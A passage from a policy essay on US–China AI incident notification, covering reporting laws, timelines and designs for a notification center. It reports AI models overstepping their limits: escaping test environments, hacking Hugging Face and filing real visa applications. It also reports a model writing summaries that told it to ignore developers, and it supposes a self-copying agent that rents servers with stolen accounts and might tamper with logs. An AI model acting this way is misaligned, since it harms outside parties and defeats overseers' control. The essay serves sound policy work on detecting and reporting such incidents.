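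In a similar incident at Anthropic, a model being tested was meant to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and that Anthropic disclosed them in October. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The State Department also runs the NRRC, so the department that would relay a warning to another government was itself one of the affected parties, and it apparently learned of the incident from Anthropic.

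After someone notices an event, the company has to decide what it was. At OpenAI, any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. Cases that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

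These deadlines apply to publication and do not commit OpenAI to telling a government by any particular date. Incidents involving a third party are also on the slowest schedule, and these include the cases a foreign government would care about most, in which a model has broken into somebody else's network. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete, which would help if it did so in these cases.

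Other developers may follow different procedures. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that there is "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards." More than two months later, Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

### The legal clocks

Several laws do set deadlines for telling a government, and they differ enormously.

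| Rule | Reportable event | Time limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; the 24-hour notice goes to a suitable police or public safety agency |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
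| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" under the act; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office |
| China's cyber incident reporting measures | Cybersecurity incident above a set level of severity | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies | The sector's regulator and the police, or the provincial cyberspace office |

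The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines by the kind of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an outside system. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm. The AI Act has a separate but similar timetable for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine.

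China's reporting deadlines are by far the shortest. Under cyber incident measures that took effect in November 2025, a provincial office that receives a report of a major incident has one more hour to pass it to the national cyberspace regulator. The central government could therefore learn of a major incident at an ordinary technology company within five hours. But the measures cover harm to networks and data, so a model that escaped from a Chinese laboratory without damaging anything might not have to be reported. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, also mentions AI safety but does not appear to set a deadline for AI developers.

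When each reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York, according to the governor's office, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. In either state, a company whose lawyers are still discussing whether an event qualifies can argue that the reporting period has not started.

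None of these rules clearly covered the September event, so OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell any government. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally becomes reportable once it has led to injuries or damages (Fortune, 2026). An exception covers dangerously deceptive behavior by a model outside an evaluation, but nothing OpenAI published suggests that the agent deceived anyone. New York's law had not taken effect. The European code might have applied if OpenAI considered the breach serious, but there was no known harm and no sign that any model weights had left the company's systems.

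A more serious incident had occurred in July, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The models gained access to a limited amount of private data. California officials said the incident did not meet the state law's reporting threshold, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. GovAI, an AI policy research group, published the brief two days before the September event.

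A California report would also give a foreign government very little information. The statute's text on Counsel Stack requires the official form to collect four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the form to cover whether the system is still running, which networks it has reached or whom to call. An engineer in Shanghai looking for an intruder would need a second message with those details.

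### What Washington now asks for

After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm quickly. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reported that the administration did not specify any penalties. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a reporting process.

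In mid-October the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for developers. The ninth is "Notify Government." CAISI, one of the agencies behind the document, appears in it under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The definitions are the most useful part. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and "may or may not affect an external party." An agent that got onto the internet from a training run meant to be offline would very likely qualify. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If developers follow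 the practices, the federal government should learn of events like the one in September, which California does not require anyone to report.

The practices also recommend that developers run drills that include reporting, and that they set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. A Chinese company that found an American AI agent in its network could in principle use such a channel, and might reach the developer before either government knew about the incident.

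### From Washington to Beijing

Once the federal government has a report, no published rule governs what happens next. CAISI would probably assess it, but has no public deadline for doing so.

A report that went only to California would still have to reach the federal government. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports on but does not require it to. State officials must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and a careful review could take several days.

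Deciding to tell China is harder, and it is not clear who would decide. Michael, at the Pentagon, is designing the process by which companies report, and the Commerce, Treasury and State departments also have a stake. Any of the four might reasonably ask for time to comment. Armitage could approve the 2001 message to Moscow himself because it concerned a military alert that everyone in Washington already knew about. An account of an American company's failure would probably go to the White House for approval.

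Drafting, translation and delivery come last. The center's procedure for urgent messages would work well for these steps, as long as a Mandarin linguist was on shift.

A Chinese report might reach Beijing within hours, because the cyber rules leave companies less freedom to delay than American companies have. It might then wait there while officials sought clearance to speak to the Americans, since they have less freedom than American officials to send a report.

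### A fast case and a slow case

The table below follows two hypothetical incidents from when a model escapes to when Beijing receives a warning. In the fast case, an American model is copying itself to servers in China and the developer's monitoring detects it. In the slow case, a model damages a few foreign companies' systems and nobody connects the damage with the developer for a month. The times are assumptions unless the table gives another basis.

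| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes; assumes that monitoring works | 30 days; assumes that staff find the escape in old logs |
| Company's decision | 2 hours; assumes that senior staff are reachable | 16 days; OpenAI's limit of 12 business days for a minor investigation, plus two weekends; assumes that the company uses all of it |
| Report to government | 20 minutes; assumes a telephone call to an official on duty at CAISI | 15 days; SB 53's limit; assumes that the company reports only to California and starts counting after its investigation |
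| Official assessment | 4 hours; assumes that the developer's engineers help | 7 days; assumes that California has to forward the report |
| Decision to tell Beijing | 2 hours; assumes that one senior official can approve it | 7 days; assumes that several departments comment |
| Translation and delivery | 30 minutes; assumes a linguist on shift and an open line | 2 days; assumes a call on the Defense Telephone Link, with the 48 hours' notice that outside analysts report |
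| Total | 9 hours | 77 days |

Sending the message takes half an hour of the nine hours in the fast case and two days of the 77 in the slow case, so even an instant link between Washington and Beijing would hardly shorten either total.

Better monitoring and a quicker internal decision would save more time than any current legal deadline. Replacing California's 15 days with New York's 72 hours would shorten the slow case from 77 days to 65, but 46 of the 77 days pass before the company starts counting toward the deadline.

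In the fast case, officials spend six of the nine hours on assessment and approval. If the government had approved a short first message in advance, a watch officer could send it about three hours after the escape, and the assessment could follow.

In the slow case, if OpenAI kept to its voluntary schedule, it would publish its findings on day 46, and the official warning would reach Beijing 31 days later. Chinese officials would already have read about the incident online and might wonder what the American government had been doing in the meantime. In September, the public report likewise came out about ten days before California's 15-day limit would have expired, had the limit applied.

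Nine hours is optimistic, partly because September 20 was a Sunday and few civilian agencies keep AI specialists on duty at weekends. If the model tampered with its developer's logs, the ten minutes could become weeks. The slow case could also take much longer, since the company may never send a report that no law requires.

### Rules that wait for harm

A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the state's narrow threshold, telling the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Legislators designed the law around catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The theft of some private data from Hugging Face falls far below that standard.

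GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Both changes would have helped with the September event, which happened in training and, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody. OpenAI also wants California to tighten the law, which it once opposed. The company has an interest in rules that would bind its competitors too, but its request weakens the claim that developers could not cope with stricter reporting.

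Forwarding every laboratory report to other governments would produce too many warnings. In one case that OpenAI disclosed on September 16, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore developers' messages. The company found 27 such summaries. A regulator might learn something from them, but the Chinese government would have no use for even one warning about them. Laboratories should report near misses to their own government, whose officials can study them and pick out the few that another state needs to know about.

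Gomez and Machado propose alerting other governments before anyone has confirmed harm. This would work only if domestic rules required laboratories to notify officials that early, which California's rule generally does not.

### Doubt about whether control was lost

A developer may know that something odd has happened and still be unsure what to call it. OpenAI's staff were able to stop the training run in September, and the agent seems to have done nothing worse than talk to a chatbot. An engineer could honestly have described the event as a loss of control, a security gap or a model being too resourceful in pursuing its task.

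The federal definition avoids part of this argument. It covers uninstructed actions by the agent that compromised the operator's controls, whether or not anyone could have regained control. A developer can usually tell from its records within a day or so whether such actions occurred. The agencies also advise companies to prepare criteria and severity scores beforehand, though they list scoring as an area for future work.

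But under the definition, an event is not primarily a control incident if the agent followed malicious instructions planted by an outsider, because the agencies count its actions as instructed. The developer would have to rule out an attacker before it could classify the event, and that can take weeks. The damage to the foreign company whose network the agent entered is the same either way, so a warning to another state should not have to wait for the classification.

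To help investigators, GovAI proposes requiring developers to preserve specified data about their models' activity and having regulators require more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular agent. Both measures would also make a warning easier for the recipient to check. If the developer has kept the agent's commands, the US government can tell China what to look for, but if the commands have been deleted, China has to take the warning on trust.

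Many incidents go unreported without any dispute over definitions. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, observe that after OpenAI's summer incident came to light, other developers quickly found similar ones that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic and Meta announced theirs within days. These companies may just not have looked for such incidents earlier, rather than hidden them, and a reporting law does little about an incident that its developer has not noticed.

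Matias and Zhang also point to systems outside large laboratories. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. If such a worm got loose, there might be no developer watching it and no company required to report it, so the first warning might have to come from its victims.

### Trade secrets, embarrassment and liability

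A useful report describes how a valuable system works and where its owner's security failed. SB 53 partly protects this information by exempting incident reports from California's public records law, according to the bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley. The exemption should make companies more candid with the state. But it would not bind a foreign government, and a company that knew its report might go to Beijing would probably leave out the most helpful details.

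The same exemption makes under-reporting difficult to measure. GovAI found that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the firms that rogue agents had breached. It did not list official reporting systems among these sources, which suggests that they reveal little. But California may hold confidential reports that outsiders don't know about. The state must begin publishing anonymized summaries in 2027, which should give a first idea of how many there are.

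According to Mission Local, OpenAI gave outside investigators access after the Hugging Face hack, but the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew and when. A foreign government would want to know this before trusting the company's next report.

A company deciding whether to call Washington would also consider what its own government might do to it. Breaking SB 53's rules carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Losing a product, as Anthropic did when the administration pressed it to disable two models, is a far greater threat.

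GovAI therefore recommends testing safe harbors, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences. The White House task force seems to have taken a similar approach, urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Safe harbors are probably a better way to get prompt reports than a threat without stated penalties, although an overly generous one would let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting quickly.

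A safe harbor in American law would not reduce the government's own reluctance to report. The model in the September event was an internal research system, and an official might hesitate to confirm to China that it existed or what it could do. A report of a failure can reveal a lead as easily as a weakness, since only a capable model gets past controls that its developer thought were adequate. OpenAI's decision to publish removed most of that concern because little was left to protect. When a company publishes quickly, its government loses little by sending the same facts through an official channel, along with a contact's name and telephone number.

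### No duty to tell another state

No American law requires officials to pass a company's incident report to a foreign government. The bodies with which SB 53 lets California share reports are all American. The voluntary federal practices recommend that developers coordinate with affected parties and notify government, but they do not commit Washington to telling anyone else. For nuclear accidents, by contrast, the 1986 convention makes a government responsible for warning other countries even when the reactor belongs to a private company.

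None of the seven recommendations in GovAI's brief deals with warning another state either. The brief calls for regulators to make developers fix failures and to spread the lessons across the industry, and for independent investigations of serious incidents. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) does call for preparation for severe cross-border incidents.

OpenAI did notify one foreign authority, the EU, of the Hugging Face hack directly. EU rules apply to OpenAI because it sells its models there. European officials did not need Washington to assess the incident, approve a message or find a translator. A government that regulates a foreign developer can get a warning from the developer itself, and for the EU this may well be quicker than any channel between states.

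China has no such route, because OpenAI does not offer its services there. Its government could not demand the company's logs or fine it for staying silent. If the agent in September had entered a Chinese hospital's network instead of a public chatbot, Chinese officials would have had to identify the intruder themselves, wait for the United States to tell them, or read about it on OpenAI's website that Friday.

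## Proposed designs for an AI notification center

Bessent called the alert system he proposed to China a "notification mechanism," according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The phrase describes the NRRC's work better than a hotline's. Neither government has published a design, so the detailed proposals come from researchers, former officials and a senator. The proposals differ most on whether Washington and Beijing need an office, a regular meeting or a legal duty.

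### An office with a technical deputy

In mid-2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, published the fullest plan for such an office. In it, Karson and Koh suggest an AI risk reduction center with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. They borrow the arrangement from the NRRC, whose deputy has traditionally been an Air Force officer. The State Department would supply the diplomats and communications, and CAISI the people who understand the models and already talk to the developers.

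The Chinese end would involve both the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Karson and Koh also consider putting the regulator in charge, because the Foreign Ministry lacks technical expertise. They want civilian agencies at both ends because they expect political disputes to disrupt military contacts sooner than civilian ones.

Messages would be voluntary and factual. A government could report that a model had escaped human control and which servers it was using, but it could not use the channel to accuse the other side, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. Three tiers would determine when and how each side used the channel. The outline does not define these tiers, but it starts from a distinction between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them, so they are probably routine exchanges, incident notices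 and emergency coordination.

The outline also excludes attacks that clearly come from a state. That keeps the office out of disputes like the one over the 2016 hacking, but a victim often can't tell at first whether a state is responsible. A Chinese engineer who found an American AI agent in a hospital network, for example, would not know whether the exclusion applied. The rule would work better if it limited accusations but still let either side ask whether an AI system belonged to the other.

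### A dialogue modeled on the maritime talks

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, proposes starting with meetings instead of an office. (Karson Elmgren helped write both IAPS plans.) A standing body would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterward. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from the civilian and military sides.

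The model for an AI dialogue between the United States and China is their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. In November 2026 the two militaries settled the agenda for their 2027 working groups, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). Godek and Elmgren think such dialogues last because they have a narrow subject and a regular calendar, as the maritime talks do. But an AI dialogue could be canceled during a dispute, as the maritime talks were in 2022, so the notification procedures should stay in force when the meetings stop.

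The two IAPS plans, one for a dialogue and one for an office, depend on each other. An office set up without a dialogue might have no agreed triggers for its use, which was the problem with the 2013 cyber link. The dialogue would need the office's staff to answer messages at any hour.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, also puts regular contact first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Kelly had some reason to think this possible. He had gone to China that spring to discuss loss of control of AI, and Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) reported in *Ahead of Beijing* that they had found a basis for structured dialogue.

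*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the talks further, to an exchange of technical practices without negotiation. It recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, partly because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. The plan would let engineers compare safety tests, but it would not specify who must call whom in an emergency.

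The designs differ on how to handle military incidents. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defense channels, including the Defense Telephone Link, for incidents involving military AI in the physical world. A case from spring 2026 shows how hard that could be. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) recounts a CNN report that US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the mistake.

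The error happened inside the military, and no AI system had escaped anyone's control. If the boarding had gone ahead, the United States would have needed to explain itself to China within minutes, but the telephone link between them reportedly takes 48 hours to arrange. A civilian center could at least have delivered the message, as the NRRC did on September 11, 2001.

### Borrowing from older agreements

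Another proposal, from an article in Lawfare, is an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" based on the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. That agreement required both countries to immediately report certain unexplained incidents, so a close copy would create a reporting duty that the IAPS outline avoids.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the idea of an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modeled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for American and Soviet crews operating near each other. A version for autonomous weapons might set how far an uncrewed ship must stay from a crewed one, or how it signals that nobody is aboard. Earlier, CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, explored notifications about AI-enabled military systems as a confidence-building measure. These ideas suit machines that meet at sea or in the air, but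 they would do little about a research model that escapes from a company in San Francisco.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that governments should agree on communication protocols before they deploy autonomous weapons. Governments usually clear up a misunderstanding by presenting evidence until both sides accept an explanation. But an AI failure may have no simple explanation, and the system's owner may be unable to promise that it won't happen again.

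In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure US–China channel modeled on the Cold War hotline. It would cover a major malfunction, a loss of control or another serious incident that threatened either country's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The channel was part of a six-point framework that also called for mandatory safety standards and for reports of serious failures. Those reports are the proposal's main advantage, because a president can't warn Beijing about a failure that a company hasn't disclosed. The framework's rules for companies would still need further legislation or executive action.

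A short undated memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, gives the most exact criteria for which incidents to report. Governments would report an incident within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Reporting would be voluntary, and a joint group of developers from both countries would review the reports. The financial threshold is far too low for a channel between governments, since a faulty trading program could lose that much in seconds.

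*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a much broader plan, carried out in stages. In the second stage, senior AI and cybersecurity officials would have secure links. The two governments would also exchange confidential yearly disclosures about high-consequence systems, leaving out model weights and algorithms, and announce large training runs and releases in advance. These announcements come closest to the NRRC's launch notices, because a developer knows when it is about to start training. They would also give the watch officers regular work. However, announcing a training run could reveal more than announcing a missile launch, because satellites would detect the launch anyway, while the training run may be a secret worth billions of dollars.

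Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose a sequence of steps for extending the NRRC model to Britain, France and China, rather than a design for AI. The first step would be briefings on how pairs of countries already exchange messages and how negotiators settled the formats. Further briefings would cover past upgrades to the links and new technology. Meanwhile, the five nuclear powers would negotiate an agreement requiring regular notices, most likely of missile launches. Russia and China could show the others the format they already use with each other. The five would build a common technical platform only after they were all used to exchanging notices.

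For an AI notification center, the order of the steps matters more than the number of countries involved. Starting with routine messages would let Chinese officials see how the exchange works before they had to report anything embarrassing. Both sides would install the equipment only once they knew what they wanted to send.

| Design | Host | Trigger | Duty to warn | Scope | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
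| Karson and Koh's center | State Department and CAISI; Chinese Foreign Ministry and internet regulator | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Voluntary | Accidents, theft and misuse, but not attacks by states | US and China |
| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Appointed representatives | For the dialogue to define | For the dialogue to define | Civilian and military; defense channels handle physical military incidents | US and China |
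| Cantwell's hotline | Open | Serious incident that threatens either country's security | Open | Malfunction, loss of control and similar emergencies | US and China |
| Agreement on the 1971 model | Leaders' hotline, as in 1971 | Unexplained incident that could lead to war | Immediate report | AI accidents | US and China |
| Agreement on the 1972 model | Armed forces, as in 1972 | Encounters between military machines | Rules of conduct | Autonomous weapons | Rival militaries |
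| Reporting memo | Existing national contact points | Harm above fixed thresholds | Voluntary, within 48 hours | AI systems in use | US and China |
| Staged plan | Senior AI and cybersecurity officials | Training run or release above a threshold | Advance notice | Most powerful systems | US and China, perhaps others |
| Gottemoeller and Zhukov's network | A center in each country | Planned missile launch, or a crisis | Required for launches | Nuclear | Five nuclear powers |

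The IAPS center has the best host of the proposed designs, but it includes no duty to warn. The design with the strongest duty to warn would use a leaders' hotline instead. The two governments could combine the two designs.

### Procedures

The NRRC could not send any of these warnings routinely today because it has no format for them. Karson and Koh suggest adapting existing schemes for classifying AI incidents, such as the OECD's common reporting framework. These schemes are designed mainly to record harm after it happens, so a warning would need extra fields for what the system is doing now and how to stop it.

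Chinese officials should help write the form from the start. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, supports exchanging safety-incident reports but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to AI Safety in China. An article from Tsinghua CISS, Tsinghua University's security center, recommends organizing the dialogue around misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two closely match the IAPS outline. Systemic risks mostly build up slowly, so they should be discussed in meetings rather than reported through notifications.

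The form should also fit the receiving office's procedures. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that Chinese emergency law has four phases (preparedness, warning, rescue and reconstruction) and that the country's cybersecurity standards committee has adopted a similar framework for AI. A Chinese duty officer will want to know which phase a message belongs to. A line reading "no harm yet, spread likely" would put it under warning.

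Real incidents are the best test of a notification trigger. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* calls the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face the first known case in which an AI system, against its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an entire attack. Yet the hack probably would not have met the IAPS outline's definition, since it did not require a large-scale response. It probably would not have met the memo's thresholds either, unless the losses passed $200,000.

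A short list of observable events would do better. Either government would send a notification when:

- someone has stolen the weights of one of its country's most capable models;
- an AI system from its country has broken into an outside network without instructions; or
- a developer has lost the ability to monitor or stop a system that can reach outside networks.

The Hugging Face hack meets the second condition. The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed with the State Department meet none of the conditions, which seems right, because Beijing could have done nothing about them. OpenAI's September escape is a closer case, but staff stopped the run, so it would probably not count either. The two governments would still have to agree on which models are "most capable," perhaps by exchanging lists of developers.

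The receiving watch officer should have to acknowledge an AI warning within 15 minutes, without seeking clearance, using a code that means only "received and legible." If no acknowledgment came, the sender would try the backup line, then the embassy.

Follow-up questions would change the center's work more, because a launch notice rarely needs any, while an engineer who receives a list of server addresses will have several within minutes. The watch officers should be able to connect technical specialists on both sides, with an interpreter, and keep a written record of the call. The two governments could agree on the first questions in advance, such as whether the system is still running and whether anyone has saved the server's records. American nuclear plants already follow a similar practice. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that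 a plant must report an incident to its regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on its severity, and then keep reporting as the event unfolds.

### Staffing

The center needs an AI researcher on call, but not on every shift. CAISI could keep one specialist available at all times with a rota of six people, each on call one week in six. The specialist would check the developer's account of the incident, help fill in the form and take technical questions from Beijing.

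Developers also need someone on call. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes designated contacts at both the companies and the responsible agency, with telephone lines open around the clock for emergencies. CAISI could keep the list and call each number every month, much as the NRRC tests its line to Moscow. The companies' contacts should be engineers or managers with authority to disclose basic facts, not press officers.

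The center could hire Mandarin speakers without waiting for Congress to pass H.R. 8086. They would need a glossary agreed with Beijing, because mistranslating "containment" or "weights" could lead an engineer to look for the wrong thing.

Who would decide to send a warning remains unsettled. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American agencies and offices with some role in AI and finds that none clearly owns bilateral risk-reduction diplomacy. China has a similar problem among its ministries, security services and armed forces. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led earlier AI talks for the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. More recently, China proposed a dialogue led by Bessent and a vice finance minister, Digital Today reported. Finance officials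 can negotiate a channel, but they should not have to approve its messages outside working hours. The president could authorize one named State Department official to approve warnings, with a deputy to act when that official is unavailable.

### Legal basis

A political commitment would be the quickest option. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, places the September 2026 plans in this category, treating them as confidence-building measures that have no verification or enforcement and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Such a commitment could still produce regular messages, as the Vienna Document does, but it would have to specify what to send.

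An executive agreement would suit the channel better. It could create a binding duty to warn and to acknowledge warnings, and it could take effect on signature, as the 1987 agreement did. It could also reverse the 1987 confidentiality rule. The list of events that trigger a warning should go in an annex that the two sides can amend at a yearly meeting, because a list written in 2027 may be outdated by 2029.

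A treaty would add little now, and the Senate debate could easily shift to chips, trade or Taiwan. A treaty would make more sense later, if many countries wanted a convention like the one on nuclear accidents.

An agreement between the two governments would not by itself require American companies to report incidents to Washington. Congress would have to pass a law requiring it, perhaps along the lines Cantwell suggests. The law should also specify what information officials may share with a foreign government, so that lawyers don't have to work this out during an emergency.

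### A sample notification

The form below is an illustration. The company, the incident and every detail in it are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | AI-0007, first warning. **Illustration only** |
| Priority | Urgent. Acknowledge within 15 minutes |
| From and to | US center, Washington, to Chinese center, Beijing |
| Sent | March 9, 2027, 06:40 UTC |
| Trigger | Developer cannot stop a system that can reach outside networks |
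| Discovered | March 9, 03:55 UTC, by the developer |
| System | Software agent made by Larkfield AI, a US company. Civilian |
| Activity | Rents servers with stolen payment accounts and starts copies of itself |
| Known copies | 14 found: 9 in the United States, 3 in Singapore, 2 in China |
| Status | Developer stopped the 9 US copies at 05:30. Others still running |
| Addresses in China | 203.0.113.24 and 203.0.113.87 |
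| Traces to look for | Folder named "lk-cache"; contact with other copies every 90 seconds |
| Known harm | Theft from payment accounts. No damage to infrastructure reported |
| Intent | No US government agency ordered this activity |
| Certainty | Confirmed: addresses. Suspected: more copies. Unknown: whether the system resists shutdown |
| Request | Save both servers' records, then disconnect them. Report the time |
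| Sharing | Recipient may inform server owners and other affected governments |
| Next update | By 12:40 UTC, or sooner if the situation changes |
| Contacts | Watch officer and CAISI duty engineer, with telephone numbers |

The message would leave Washington at 1:40 a.m. and reach Beijing in the middle of the afternoon, local time. It would leave out the model's name, the system's other abilities and how it got out, because a Chinese engineer wouldn't need that information to disconnect two servers.

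The line about intent would be the hardest to fill in. Chinese leaders would read it first, but neither CAISI nor the watch officer would know about a secret intelligence operation. Someone with access to such programs, possibly at the White House, would have to confirm the statement. If that took too long, the center should send everything else and mark the line "being checked." Beijing would notice the gap, so officials should decide beforehand who will check the statement and how quickly.

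The certainty field lets a government send a warning before it understands the event. The field also makes a later correction less awkward, because the government did not present a suspicion as fact in its first message.

### Objections to a channel

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list mistrust among the main obstacles, although experts still see room for cooperation on crisis management. Much of the mistrust concerns what a warning would reveal. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue AI safety talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade Congress, but a Chinese official could see it as a reason to stay away. Fujimoto and Benz also acknowledge a long-standing criticism of arms control, that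 a state that reveals a weakness may invite a rival to exploit it.

A well-designed notification form limits how much a warning reveals by describing what the AI system is doing but not how it works. If copies are already running on the other country's servers, its engineers can study them anyway, so the warning gives away less. This argument is weaker for a theft or for an incident that never left the laboratory. Governments will probably withhold some of those warnings, and an agreement that relied on receiving all of them would fail early.

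A warning could also be false. A government might attack a network and blame a runaway agent, or invent an agent to get a rival to disconnect useful servers. Arms inspectors can take physical measurements, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no comparable way to verify what an AI system will do. The recipient can still check the addresses, file names and timing in a message like the sample. Those details cannot prove that the incident was an accident, so the recipient should treat the warning as a lead to investigate and maintain its own defenses. Honest false alarms matter less, as long as the form allows the sender to withdraw them.

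Fear of blame might prevent more warnings than fear of spying. According to Digital Today, the two governments discussed a "no-blame hotline" for AI incidents. They could agree that a warning is not an admission of liability and that neither will quote it publicly without the other's consent. This could not stop a hospital in Shanghai harmed by an incident from seeking compensation, and it shouldn't. A government that was caught hiding an incident would face anger over its silence as well as the compensation claim.

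Karson and Koh raise a related American worry that China might demand concessions for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally at risk, and they see signs of this in Beijing's recent attention to AI emergencies. But an election or an impressive new model can change how each government sees its risk. A stronger protection is that the United States benefits from sending its own warnings even if China never sends one, because if an American AI agent is running uncontrolled in Chinese networks, Washington needs Beijing to know that it was an accident.

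The worry about false comfort is harder to answer. Officials who believed a channel would work might spend less on detecting rogue systems themselves. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* warns that an AI hotline could go unused, citing a call that the Chinese military did not connect. It also cites the 2015 promise by Washington and Beijing not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage, which was short-lived and impossible to enforce.

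The 2015 promise depended on each government's judgment of the other's intent. A notification agreement has simpler requirements, such as an acknowledgment within 15 minutes, and both sides can tell immediately when one is missed. Tests and exercises would therefore expose a broken connection before an emergency, but they would not reveal an incident that a government had chosen to hide. American planners should assume that China will not report some incidents, and should not treat a month without notifications as evidence that nothing happened.

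### The existing center or a new one

Using the existing center would cost less than opening a new one. A new office with a watch officer and a linguist on each shift would need at least ten people before it received any messages. The NRRC already has watch officers, manuals and experience answering messages. It could probably begin line tests with Beijing within months of an agreement, while a new office would still need to find a secure room.

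The best argument for a new office is that Beijing might see an AI link to the NRRC as a way to draw China into nuclear arms control. AI specialists may also prefer to work at CAISI, close to the developers. And an AI incident that disabled the NRRC's equipment could interrupt notifications about missiles.

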